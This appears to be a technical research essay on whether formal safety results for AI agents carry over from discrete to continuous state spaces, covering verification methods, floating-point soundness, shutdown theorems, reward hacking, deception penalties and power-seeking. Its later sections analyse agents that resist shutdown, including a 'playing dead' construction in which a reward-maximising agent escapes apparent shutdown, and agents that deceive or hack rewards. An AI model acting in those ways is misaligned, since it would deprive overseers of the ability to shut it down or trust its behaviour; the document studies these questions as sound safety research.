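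The networks lose the guarantee, though. DeepReach's training penalises errors in the equation equally in both directions, and an estimate that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe. Givens and colleagues instead train the network towards a deliberately pessimistic function. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never exceeds V and lies at most ετ below it, where ε is a margin the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 3 seconds, the cart's 0.375 m would shrink by at most 0.3 m, so the cart would still count as safe.

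A trained network only approximates that solution. Givens and colleagues show how to correct for its largest remaining error anywhere in the state space, but they note that finitely many samples can give only a probabilistic estimate of that error. Their method misclassified fewer unsafe states than the methods they compared it with, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't prove that a system is safe.

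### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete jumps. It describes them as programs made of assignments, tests, choices, repetitions and differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that it holds after at least one.

Suppose that the cart's controller acts at least once every T seconds and can either brake or coast. It may coast only if x + vT + v²/2 ≤ 10. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) calls this arrangement time-triggered control. The safety claim is

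x + v²/2 ≤ 10 → [(control; motion)\*] x ≤ 10

where "motion" is a differential equation that runs for at most T seconds, and the star means any number of repetitions. The proof goes as follows:

1. To deal with the repetition, find a condition that each round preserves. Here it is x + v²/2 ≤ 10, which holds at the start and implies x ≤ 10.
2. To deal with the choice, prove separately that braking and coasting preserve the condition.
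3. Braking leaves x + v²/2 unchanged, as the barrier calculation showed.
4. Coasting leaves v unchanged and adds at most vT to x, which the controller's test has already allowed for.

A computer can check every step of the proof, which covers uncountably many states and any sequence of decisions, even though the controller is digital and acts only at separate moments. With T = 0.1, the coasting test fails at 6.9 m and 2.4 m/s, so this controller brakes at once. In the same state, the earlier cart waited for the next reading and touched the wall.

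The same logic underlies the formulas that Jeannin and colleagues proved for ACAS X. *CESAR* (2023) derives the controller's tests automatically. Its example is a train much like the cart, for which braking is always safe but accelerating is safe only with enough track ahead. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the logic to a neural network that drives a car on a straight highway. Engineers can check the network's decisions against the proven conditions while it drives, or verify beforehand that the network obeys them.

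### Platzer's equivalence

No proof system of this kind can prove every true statement about hybrid systems, for reasons that go back to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Platzer therefore studied what the logic could derive if it were given all the true statements about one type of system. He had already shown that it could derive all the rest from the true statements about continuous systems. *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) shows that the true statements about discrete systems are enough too, and sums this up as "hybrid = continuous = discrete". *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (2023) later proved a similar result for a different logic.

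Platzer uses "discrete" in a different sense from Garcia, so this result does not supply the missing step in Garcia's argument. Platzer's discrete systems are programs that change real-valued variables in steps. They replace continuous motion with Euler's method, which repeats the update s := s + h f(s) for a small time step h. Position and speed can still take any real value, so the state space remains uncountable and is not divided into cells.

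Even the time step can't be arbitrary. Under braking, each Euler step adds an error of h²/2 to the cart's stopping point. From (6.5, 2.5), the calculated stopping point with half-second steps is 10.25 m, past the wall, although the real cart stops at 9.625 m. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it is 9.75 m. The approximation correctly classifies this state as safe only with steps below about 0.3 seconds. For a cart at the same speed that would stop 1 cm short of the wall, the steps must be below about 8 milliseconds, and no step is short enough for every safe state.

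Platzer's axiom takes account of this. Let F be a region without its boundary, such as x < 10. The axiom states that the system always stays in F exactly when, for every time limit t, there are a tolerance ε > 0 and a maximum step h₀ > 0 such that every Euler approximation with a step shorter than h₀ stays at least ε inside F until t. The order matters, because ε and h₀ may depend on t. Platzer bounds the error of Euler's method at time t by

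(h/2) × M × (e^(Lt) − 1)/L

where M is the largest size of the solution's second derivative up to then and L limits how fast nearby states can separate. The error shrinks in proportion to h, but the bound grows exponentially with time.

He illustrates the danger with a point that moves around a circle. Each Euler step of length h multiplies the computed point's distance from the centre by √(1 + h²), so with quarter-second steps, a point that starts at distance 1 is about 3.4 away after ten seconds. Smaller steps slow the drift, but with any fixed step the computed point eventually leaves every bounded region, so a true claim that the real point stays within some distance looks false. The method can also make a false claim look true, such as the claim that the real point moves strictly outside the circle, because every approximation after the first step lies there.

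A table of cells that follows each cell's centre has none of these safeguards, because it fixes one resolution, allows no tolerance and does not establish what happens at finer resolutions. Platzer's theorem supports discrete reasoning that includes a proof for all sufficiently short steps, which is a much stronger requirement than being digital. The theorem also assumes a source of true statements about discrete programs, and no algorithm can supply them all.

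One later result needs no such source. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) notes that no algorithm can confirm every true claim that a hybrid system reaches a given state. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, show that an algorithm can do this for claims that stay true under a sufficiently small disturbance. They restrict the logic so that goals use strict inequalities, such as x > 9.9 instead of x ≥ 9.9, and controllers can't test whether a real number is exactly 0. Every true claim of this restricted type has a proof. The restriction matters little to engineers, since no sensor could detect the difference. However, the result covers only claims that some run reaches a region, not claims that no run ever does.

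### Neural abstractions

A neural abstraction divides the state space into regions, as a grid does, but keeps the motion inside each region continuous. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) approximate the law of motion f with a neural network N made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and in each region it is a linear function plus a constant.

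Suppose air resistance slows the cart by an extra 0.1v² m/s². For speeds v from 0 to 4 m/s, two straight lines can approximate this curve, 0.2v − 0.05 below 2 m/s and 0.6v − 0.85 above. A network with two ReLU units can represent both lines, and the error never exceeds 0.05 m/s². The abstract cart then follows the straight-line law plus an unknown disturbance of up to 0.05 m/s² in either direction.

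The abstraction is conservative because the disturbance can always make up the difference between f and N. Two regions replace many cells here because they only have to follow the curve in the law of motion.

The proof depends on the error bound holding at every point. Abate and colleagues train the network on sample points, then use a solver to check the whole region for any point where the bound fails. If it finds one, they add that point and others near it to the samples and train again. On standard test problems, the method performed about as well as Flow\*, an established verification tool. It also handled some systems whose rates of change are too abrupt for Flow\*.

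### Missing certificates and wrong models

The most practical objection is that certificates are hard to find. The cart's B was easy to find because it is an energy balance. The cart's kinetic energy per kilogram is v²/2, and braking uses it up at a constant rate per metre. Few systems are this easy. Abate and colleagues noted that the largest model in an annual competition for verification tools had seven variables.

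Two methods can make the search for a certificate easier. Samari and colleagues describe certificates that may rise by a limited amount for up to k − 1 steps, provided there is no net rise over any k consecutive steps. Such a function may exist where an ordinary certificate doesn't. A certificate is also usually easier to check than to find, so an unreliable method, such as a neural network, can propose candidates for a reliable method to check. Proofs in 80 dimensions are still not routine with these methods.

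Failing to find a certificate also does not show whether the system is safe, as Samari and colleagues point out. The system may be unsafe, or the search may have covered the wrong functions. A failed check on a conservative grid is just as inconclusive, but it produces a path that an engineer can examine. The exact Hamilton–Jacobi value function is conclusive either way, since a negative value shows that the disturbance can force a failure, but it is the hardest of these functions to compute.

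The model may also be wrong. If worn brakes slow the cart by only 0.8 m/s², the proof with B still holds for the model but no longer covers the real cart. Samari and colleagues write that the gap between a fitted model and the real system is hard to quantify. A designer who knows the worst case can build it into the proof by replacing v²/2 with v²/1.6. Givens and colleagues also prove that if the error in their equation is at least ε on the safe side everywhere, the result still holds when H is wrong by up to ε. Neither method covers a failure that nobody thought to include. But a grid built from the same equations would have the same flaws, so model error is a reason to distrust models in general, not to discretise them.

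### Real numbers and rounded arithmetic

The objection closest to Garcia's remark about digital hardware is that these proofs use real numbers, while the agent's computer rounds. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound the outputs of an ideal neural network and still fail to bound those of the deployed network. The deployed network's outputs depend on the precision and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order may change from run to run. Every verifier they tested failed on networks built to exploit these differences. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round.

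Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied certificates that an image classifier's answer stays the same for every image within a given distance of the original. On three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances used in practice, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search found no false certificates for the test images.

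He then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its rounding errors became much larger. The network's accuracy barely changed, and the original method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The certificates for normal networks had held up because the rounding errors happened to be small, a condition the method never checked.

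Murray's remedy is to keep the proof over real numbers, separately bound how far rounding can move the outputs, and require a correspondingly larger margin. The larger margin ruled out few certificates on most of his networks. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified.

Controllers can be designed in the same way. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) accounts for both sampling in time and finite precision. For the cart, at speeds up to 4 m/s, errors from the 12-bit and 10-bit sensors can shift the calculated stopping point by just under 19 mm. 32-bit arithmetic adds a few thousandths of a millimetre. If the controller coasts only when its calculated value of x + vT + v²/2 is at most 9.98, the 2 cm margin covers both errors, and the proof over real numbers applies to the cart with the digital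 controller.

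## Whether theorems about safe agents survive in continuous state spaces

An engineer can add a margin to a proof about real numbers so that it also covers a digital controller that rounds. Garcia proposes working in the opposite direction, proving results for discrete states first and extending them later if the world turns out not to be discrete. Proofs that never use the number of states extend almost unchanged. Other proofs add up a quantity over all states, pair states one by one, or rely on the smallest distance between two states, and those steps fail in a continuous space unless a new condition is added.

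### Garcia's formulas

Garcia writes i(s) for how well state s matches the designers' intentions, u(s) for the score that the agent's utility function gives it, and i′(s) for the agent's own estimate of i(s). He assumes that a capable agent can find an estimate that is better than its utility function, in the sense that

Σ |i(s) − i′(s)| < Σ |i(s) − u(s)|

where both sums run over all states.

Each cell counts once in these sums, so the choice of grid can decide the comparison. Suppose that i′ is wrong by 0.1 everywhere on the left half of the cart's track and by 0.8 everywhere on the right half, while u is wrong by 0.5 everywhere. With ten cells on each half, the errors add up to 9 for i′ and 10 for u, so i′ is the better approximation. A modeller who wants more detail near the wall might use ten cells on the left and twenty on the right. The totals are then 17 for i′ and 15 for u, so u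 is better, although the agent, the track and the designers' intentions have not changed.

If there are infinitely many states, both sums can be infinite, and then neither is smaller. This can already happen in Garcia's model, which allows infinitely many discrete states.

A continuous version would replace the sums with integrals, which require a measure, a rule for how much weight each region of the state space gets. If the right half has weight p and the left half 1 − p, the average error of i′ is 0.1 + 0.7p, which is below 0.5 only if p is less than 4/7, or about 57%. Giving equal weight to equal ranges does not settle p, because the weights depend on which quantity one divides up. Suppose that i′ is wrong by 0.1 at speeds below 2 m/s and by 0.8 at speeds from 2 to 4 m/s. Equal weight per unit of speed gives the faster range a weight of ½, so i′ wins with an average error of 0.45. Equal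 weight per unit of kinetic energy gives it ¾, because energy grows with the square of speed, so i′ loses with an average error of 0.625. One could instead weight states by how often the agent visits them, but that depends on the agent's policy, which depends on i′.

Garcia could fix this by choosing a measure, since he uses the inequality only to define a better approximation. But when he argues about how the agent avoids correction, he compares i′ at particular states. An estimate with a small average error can be badly wrong at the one state where the designers would intervene.

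His argument about deception has a different problem, which is that it can require penalties with no upper limit when there are infinitely many states, whether or not they are continuous. He argues that unless the agent is certain of deceiving people successfully, a suitable penalty for failure always makes honesty the better strategy. Suppose that successful deception gains the agent 1 unit of utility compared with honesty, and that failure loses it K units. Deception is then better than honesty if its probability of success is above K/(K + 1), so a penalty of 99 deters it up to a probability of 99%. If the agent has finitely many opportunities to deceive and none is certain to succeed, one of them has the highest probability of success, and a large enough K deters them all. With infinitely many opportunities, the probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 1, and then no single K is enough.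 Garcia's formula allows the penalty to vary from state to state, but the penalties would then be unbounded, and many theorems about MDPs assume bounded rewards.

### Whether a best state or policy exists

Suppose that a state is a number x with 0 ≤ x < 1, and that its utility is u(x) = x. If a modeller divides this range into ten equal cells and represents each by its centre, the best state is 0.95. With a hundred cells, it is 0.995. Every finite grid has a best state, but the continuous space has none, because the point halfway between x and 1 is always better than x. A theorem about what an agent does once it reaches the best state would hold on every grid, but the continuous space would contain no state to which it applied.

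Including the endpoint 1 solves the problem. More generally, a best state exists if the utility function is continuous and the state space is compact. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

For policies, the set of actions matters more than the set of states. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, describe two conditions, both due to Schäl, under which the set of achievable expected rewards is compact, so that some policy achieves the maximum. Condition (S) requires the probability of landing in any given set of states to change continuously with the action. Condition (W) requires only that the average of any continuous function of the next state change continuously with the present state and action. Both conditions also require the rewards to be suitably continuous.

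Condition (S) holds whenever the set of actions is finite. A cart whose brake is either on or off therefore has an optimal policy even if its position and speed are continuous, provided that rewards are bounded and discounted. A cart with a pedal fails condition (S) if its motion is deterministic. Pressing the pedal slightly harder changes the cart's next position, so the probability of landing exactly on the original point falls from 1 to 0. Condition (W) allows this jump in probability, but the rewards can still prevent an optimal policy from existing. For example, the earlier cart had no best braking delay because its reward dropped to zero as soon as it touched the wall. If it could touch the wall without losing its reward, a delay of 1.5 seconds would be best.

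If rewards are bounded, then for any starting state and any margin, however small, some policy comes within that margin of the least upper bound on achievable value, even when no policy is optimal. Theorems about near-optimal policies are therefore easier to extend to continuous state spaces than theorems about optimal ones.

Some facts about improving a policy also depend on the number of states being finite. In a finite discounted MDP, one can improve any policy that is not optimal by changing its action in a single state. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) points out that many problems of current interest are not finite. In a noisy continuous world, the agent is almost never in any one exact state, so changing its action there does not affect its expected reward, and an improvement has to change the policy over a whole region of states.

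### The bisimulation metric and the shutdown theorem

In their work on whether accepting shutdown carries over to similar settings, Gunter and colleagues measure similarity with the bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced for finite MDPs in 2004. The distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T W(P(s, a), P(t, a))]

The first term compares the immediate rewards. The second compares the probability distributions of the next state, using the earth mover's distance W. W is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to 1, and c_T is at least the discount factor γ.

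The definition is circular, because W measures distances with d itself. One can still calculate d by starting with 0 for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c_T, so the values converge. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, which means they offer the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures.

Suppose, for example, that a machine has a standby level y between 0 and 1. At y = 0 it is off for good. At any other level, in each step it wakes fully with probability y, jumping to level 1, and otherwise stays where it is. Its reward per step is y. With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = γ = 0.9, its distance from being off is

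d(0, y) = y / (0.1 + 0.9y)

A fully awake machine is at distance 1 from off. A machine at y = 0.001 is only about 0.0099 from off, although it is certain to wake eventually, after 1,000 steps on average.

Gunter and colleagues compare two MDPs by applying the same formula to pairs of states, one from each MDP. They then match each state with its closest counterpart in the other MDP and take the largest of the resulting distances.

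They call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of optimal takes at most N steps on average to reach a shutdown state. Their main theorem, Theorem 5.7, is that for every (N, ε)-safe MDP there is a number δ > 0 such that any MDP less than δ away is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its shutdown states are isolated. Isolated here means that every other state is more than √δ away from them. The proof goes as follows:

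1. Merge all bisimilar states of the original MDP.
2. Choose δ below half the smallest distance between any two remaining states, so that each state of the changed MDP has exactly one counterpart.
3. Show that the transition probabilities between counterparts differ by at most √δ.
4. Calculate the expected time to shutdown from the finite table of these probabilities. A small enough change in the table adds at most one step.

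The guarantee is modest even for finite MDPs. As Gunter and colleagues point out, adding a small chance of shutdown to every transition makes any MDP count as safe. If that chance is one in a million per step, N is a million. The agent may also resist shutdown for a while before allowing it.

### "Playing dead"

Theorem 5.10 shows why the shutdown states have to be isolated. Gunter and colleagues start with a safe MDP that has one shutdown state, where all rewards are 0. They add a "playing dead" state and redirect to it every transition that used to lead to shutdown. In the new state, one action earns a small reward δ and returns the agent to ordinary activity with probability δ. All other actions earn nothing and leave the agent in that state.

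If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new state is at most δ/(1 − γ + γδ) away from true shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.0099, the same value as for the standby machine. The changed MDP is therefore very close to the original, but no policy can shut down in it, because the construction has removed every route to true shutdown. An agent that maximises its reward also chooses the action that lets it escape the new state, since returning to work is worth more than staying.

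On a finite grid, the shutdown states are a positive distance from all other states, unless another state is exactly bisimilar to one of them. This distance can shrink as the grid becomes finer, as the table shows for the standby machine with γ = 0.9. Other states must be more than √δ away from the shutdown states, so δ must be less than the square of the distance.

| Spacing of standby levels | Distance from off to the nearest other state | Upper limit on δ |
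|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.0084 |
| 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

On fine grids, making the spacing ten times smaller makes the permitted change nearly a hundred times smaller. If the standby level is continuous, the distance to the nearest other state is 0, so the theorem permits no change.

### Why isolation fails in a connected space

Gunter and colleagues do not prove anything about continuous states, but a short argument shows that the standby machine is typical. It needs three assumptions:

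- The state space is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece.
- Some states are shutdown states and some are not.
- The bisimulation distance is continuous, so d(s, t) approaches 0 as t approaches s.

In a connected state space, the shutdown states cannot be separated from all other states by a fixed distance r > 0. Let D(s) be the distance from s to the shutdown states. D is 0 at every shutdown state, and if such an r existed, D would be at least r at every other state. But D is continuous, and a continuous function on a connected space cannot go from 0 to r without taking the values in between.

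The third assumption holds, for instance, if the state space is compact, there are finitely many actions, and the rewards and next-state distribution vary continuously with the present state in the sense of condition (W). Each round of the calculation then gives a continuous function, and these functions converge at the same guaranteed rate in every state, so their limit is also continuous.

The shutdown theorem is therefore still true in such a space, but it guarantees nothing because its condition never holds. Gunter and colleagues hope to use continuous versions of bisimulation, which define a distance between states but cannot make any state isolated.

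A discrete off-mode might keep "off" states a minimum distance from "on" states. Suppose the state consists of a mode, either "on" or "off", and continuous quantities such as position and speed. The state space of this hybrid system has two separate pieces, so the argument above no longer applies. However, the two pieces can still be very close in the bisimulation metric, which does not depend on the names of the modes. For example, a machine that is on but receives almost no reward and hardly ever moves is very close to one that is off. One sufficient condition for a minimum distance is that in every "on" state, at least one action has a reward that differs by at least r from its reward in the "off" mode. By the formula, the distance is then at least c_R × r, or 0.01 if both numbers are 0.1.

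Even then, the theorem needs a new proof, because Step 2 uses the smallest distance between any two different states, and within the "on" mode that distance is still 0. The designer also has to justify the two modes physically. The contact in a power switch passes through other positions between on and off, and a two-mode model is reasonable only if the contact can't come to rest in one of them.

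A weaker guarantee doesn't need isolation. At standby level y, the probability that the machine wakes within T steps is at most Ty. For y = 0.001 and T = 10, this bound is 1%. If the operators need only ten steps to remove the battery, it matters little that the machine would eventually have woken.

### The theorem for language models

Gunter and colleagues' second theorem is about one fixed policy, such as a language model, rather than all near-optimal policies. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input at some layer of the network) and facts about the world that the model cannot observe. The actions are the tokens the model can produce. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that the action probabilities change smoothly with the embedding, at a rate of at most b.

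Suppose that the embeddings shift slightly, because users phrase their requests differently from the testers, and that the transition probabilities change slightly too. Gunter and colleagues measure the size of the change by

½ × |S| × b × ‖δS‖ + ‖δT‖

where |S| is the number of states, ‖δS‖ is the sum of the distances that the embeddings move, and ‖δT‖ is the sum of all the changes in the transition probabilities. If the change is small enough, the probability that the model eventually shuts down falls by at most this size multiplied by

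1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the longer the model tends to run before it shuts down. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. But the probability of eventual shutdown can jump upwards, because a tiny chance of shutdown at each step makes shutdown certain in a model that would otherwise run forever.

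The embedding space is continuous, but the formula depends on the number of points in it. If there are 1,000 states, each embedding moves by 0.001, and b is 1, the first term is ½ × 1,000 × 1 = 500, which is far too large for the bound to be useful. With 2,000 states and the same shift in each embedding, the term is 2,000. Doubling the number of states quadruples the measured change, although each input moves no further. As the number of states grows without limit, the bound becomes infinite.

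A different argument bounds the fall in the probability of shutdown without counting states. Suppose the original system and the changed one run side by side, using the same random numbers wherever possible. Suppose also that they diverge with probability at most η in each step, and that the original run takes N steps on average to reach either shutdown or a state from which shutdown is impossible. The probability that the two runs diverge before then is at most ηN, so the probability of shutdown falls by at most ηN. If no embedding moves by more than m, the model's own contribution to η is at most bm/2. With b = 1, m = 0.001 and N = 100, the probability of shutdown falls by at most 5 percentage points, if nothing else changes.

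This version applies to continuous states. It works well if the next state depends on a random choice among tokens, but it is useless for a cart that moves exactly according to its equations, because the slightest shift changes every later position and so makes η equal to 1.

Another difficulty is unrelated to continuity. Gunter and colleagues expect more capable models to distinguish testing from deployment more easily, which would move the embeddings of test and deployment inputs further apart. They note that testers can at least measure this.

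### Reward hacking with finite and infinite sets of policies

Reward hacking occurs when an agent does well by the reward function its designers wrote, called the proxy, but badly by the one they meant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank at least one pair of policies in that set in opposite orders.

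In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room it cleans. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses a true ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Some unhackable proxies are uninteresting. A trivial one gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent one ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any others exist, and for MDPs with finitely many states and actions they get two opposite answers:

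- If the set of policies is finite, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent.
- If the set contains all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, then no such proxy exists for any non-trivial reward function.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the positive answer covers all of them. With 50 states and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

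*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the positive result by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A set of two policies shows why this condition is needed. Two reward functions are equivalent if they agree on which policy is better, hackable if they disagree, and trivial if one of them scores both policies equally, and there is no other case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a two-policy set, consisting of the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward function and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired and true rewards are not hackable relative to it. Comparing two expected rewards in this way does not depend on whether the states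 are discrete.

In a continuous state space, the positive answer for deterministic policies can turn into a negative one. Feinberg and Piunovskiy call an MDP atomless if each individual state has probability 0, both at the start and after every action. They prove that in a discounted atomless MDP with bounded rewards, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected rewards that stochastic policies can. A cart subject to random disturbances illustrates why. Its controller could brake when the fourth decimal of its position is even and coast when it is odd. This rule is deterministic, but the disturbances make its choices much like coin tosses. A grid with cells a metre wide rules out such policies because it treats all positions within a cell as the same state.

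Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem implies that the positive result fails here, because two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected rewards J₁ and J₂ under the two reward functions. The points for all policies form a convex set, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. By the theorem, the deterministic policies alone fill the same set. If the set has any area, it contains two points with one below and to the right of the other, so the reward functions rank two deterministic policies in opposite orders and are hackable. If it has no area, it is a single point or a line segment. The reward functions are equivalent if the segment rises and hackable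 if it falls, and at least one of them is trivial if the set is a point or a horizontal or vertical segment.

The part of this argument about all policies does not assume that the MDP is atomless, so it extends Skalse and colleagues' negative result for the set of all stochastic policies to continuous state spaces in general. Their theorem also covers many smaller sets of policies, some of which would need a separate proof.

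The result for deterministic policies needs the atomless condition, which excludes both a cart that moves exactly according to its equations and a shutdown state that the agent can enter with positive probability. Feinberg and Piunovskiy have a more general theorem that allows one such final state, with no further rewards, if every policy reaches it fast enough.

Garcia's remark about hardware helps here, because a digital controller with finite memory has only finitely many deterministic policies, even in a continuous world. Skalse and colleagues' proof of the positive result uses the visit counts of those policies, so it should still apply. But the earlier controller, with 4.2 million pairs of readings and two commands, has 2 to the power of 4.2 million policies. The proof finds a proxy by gradually changing the original reward function until two policies first tie. With so many policies,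 the first tie probably comes almost at once, so the proxy would hardly differ from the original.

### World models

A discretised model is one kind of imperfect world model, so the main result of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bears directly on Garcia's assumption. The paper keeps the reward function fixed and compares two sets of transition probabilities, such as the true ones and an agent's approximation. The pair is exploitable if some policy is better than another under one set and worse under the other. For finite MDPs, the paper proves that every pair is exploitable on the set of all stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, unless one set is trivial or the two are equivalent.

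With finitely many states and actions, a policy's expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the proof depends on this. Continuous states have no such formula in general, and the paper leaves them to future work. However, if the agent may pick one of two policies at random at the start and follow it from then on, the pairs of expected rewards again form a convex set, whatever the state space, so the convexity argument settles this case.

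The paper also limits how serious the reversals can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action, the true and approximate distributions of the next state differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then the two models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

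H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, H is about 32.6 steps. The formula does not contain the number of states, so the result should extend to continuous state spaces. But if the cart moves deterministically and the model's prediction is a millimetre off, the total variation error δ is 1 and H is only 1 + ε. Total variation is the wrong way to measure error in such systems.

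Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, because one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Their theorem also assumes a finite environment, and it concerns the probabilities of moving from one particular state to another, which are all 0 in an atomless world. A continuous version would have to recover the probabilities of reaching whole regions, and the regions for which it could do so would depend on the goals the agent can pursue.

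### Power-seeking

Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown, for most reward functions in many MDPs. Their theorems also assume finitely many states, and what counts as "most" depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is optimal with probability 75%.

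Suppose the modeller now distinguishes ten positions in which the agent could be shut down, and lets the agent choose among them. If all thirteen outcomes are equally likely to be the best, staying on is optimal with probability only 3/13, or about 23%. As with Garcia's sums, the choice of cells has reversed the conclusion. With continuous states, one cannot count outcomes, so a theorem of this kind would need an explicit probability distribution over reward functions and a reason to think it describes real agents' goals.

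### Which results carry over

| Result | With continuous states | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies exist for finitely many actions | Carries over | Condition (S) holds |
| No interesting unhackable proxy for all stochastic policies | Carries over | Expected rewards form a convex set |
| Limited disagreement between world models | Should carry over | The bound does not count states, but is useless for exact motion |
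| Optimal policies exist for a continuous range of actions | Needs a condition | Suitable continuity, such as (S) or (W) |
| Garcia's comparison of approximations | Needs a condition | A chosen measure |
| Shutdown theorem for near-optimal policies | Needs conditions and a new proof | An "off" mode that no other state resembles |
| Shutdown theorem for language models | Needs a new measure of change | Divergence per step, not a sum over states |
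| Power-seeking | Needs a condition | A distribution over reward functions |
| Recovering an agent's world model | Needs a new statement | Regions in place of single states |
| Exploitability for all stationary policies | Open | The proof uses a formula for finite MDPs |
| One penalty deters all uncertain deception | Can fail | Success can come arbitrarily close to certain |
| Isolated shutdown states | Fails in a connected space | The bisimulation distance is continuous |
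| An interesting unhackable proxy for all deterministic policies | Fails in atomless MDPs | Deterministic policies can match stochastic ones |

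## How fine a discretisation must be and what it costs

Gunter and colleagues suggest approximating continuous environments with a sufficiently fine discrete model. This assumes that some resolution is fine enough, that someone can identify it, and that a computer can handle the number of cells it requires. The first assumption fails for their shutdown theorem on the standby machine, because every finer grid permits a smaller change. But surprisingly coarse cells can be enough for ordinary machine control.

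### How many cells a controller needs

Suppose a quantity x triples at every step, and a controller can then shift it by any amount. At the start, the controller knows only that x lies in an interval 1 m long. If it receives one bit per step, it can learn which half of the interval contains x. That leaves 0.5 m of uncertainty, which tripling turns into 1.5 m. The controller can move this interval but can't shrink it, so the uncertainty grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 m after ten. With two bits per step, the controller can learn which quarter contains x, so the uncertainty falls to 0.75 m after one step and to less than 6 cm after ten.

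The data-rate theorem generalises this calculation. If x grows by a factor of a per step and the controller can distinguish M cells, each step multiplies the uncertainty by a/M. The controller therefore needs more than log₂ a bits per step on average. If x triples each step, this threshold is about 1.58 bits, and eight bits every five steps are just enough because 2⁸ = 256 is slightly more than 3⁵ = 243.

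A system with several variables can grow in several directions, each with its own factor (the size of an eigenvalue). The theorem then uses the sum of the logarithms of all the factors above 1. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits various authors with this formula for linear systems without noise, and Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended the theory to random disturbances.

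If a quantity triples at each step, three cells are just enough to keep the uncertainty about it constant without disturbances. Three cells can't reduce the uncertainty, so every disturbance adds to it. Stabilising the quantity therefore takes more than three cells, and the number of cells must be whole. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that if a quantity is multiplied by a at each step and the number of cells stays the same, the smallest number that works is ⌊a⌋ + 1, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. For a = 3, this gives four cells, or two bits.

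More cells make the control tighter, but only up to a point. If each disturbance is at most B in either direction, the controller can keep x within

B / (1 − a/M)

of its target. With tripling and disturbances of up to 1 cm, four cells keep x within 4 cm and eight keep it within 1.6 cm. No number of cells gets below 1 cm, because the latest disturbance arrives after the latest correction.

If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with Gaussian noise, no fixed set of cells works, however many there are. Eventually a disturbance pushes x so far outside the range of the cells that the controller cannot recover. Kostina and colleagues therefore let the cells change size. For growth factors below 2, their controller needs only one bit per step. The bit usually gives the sign of x, but occasionally it indicates whether x is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops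 correcting and rapidly widens the range until it contains x again.

This keeps the average of certain powers of x's size bounded, but it doesn't keep x inside a safe set forever, which no controller could do with Gaussian noise.

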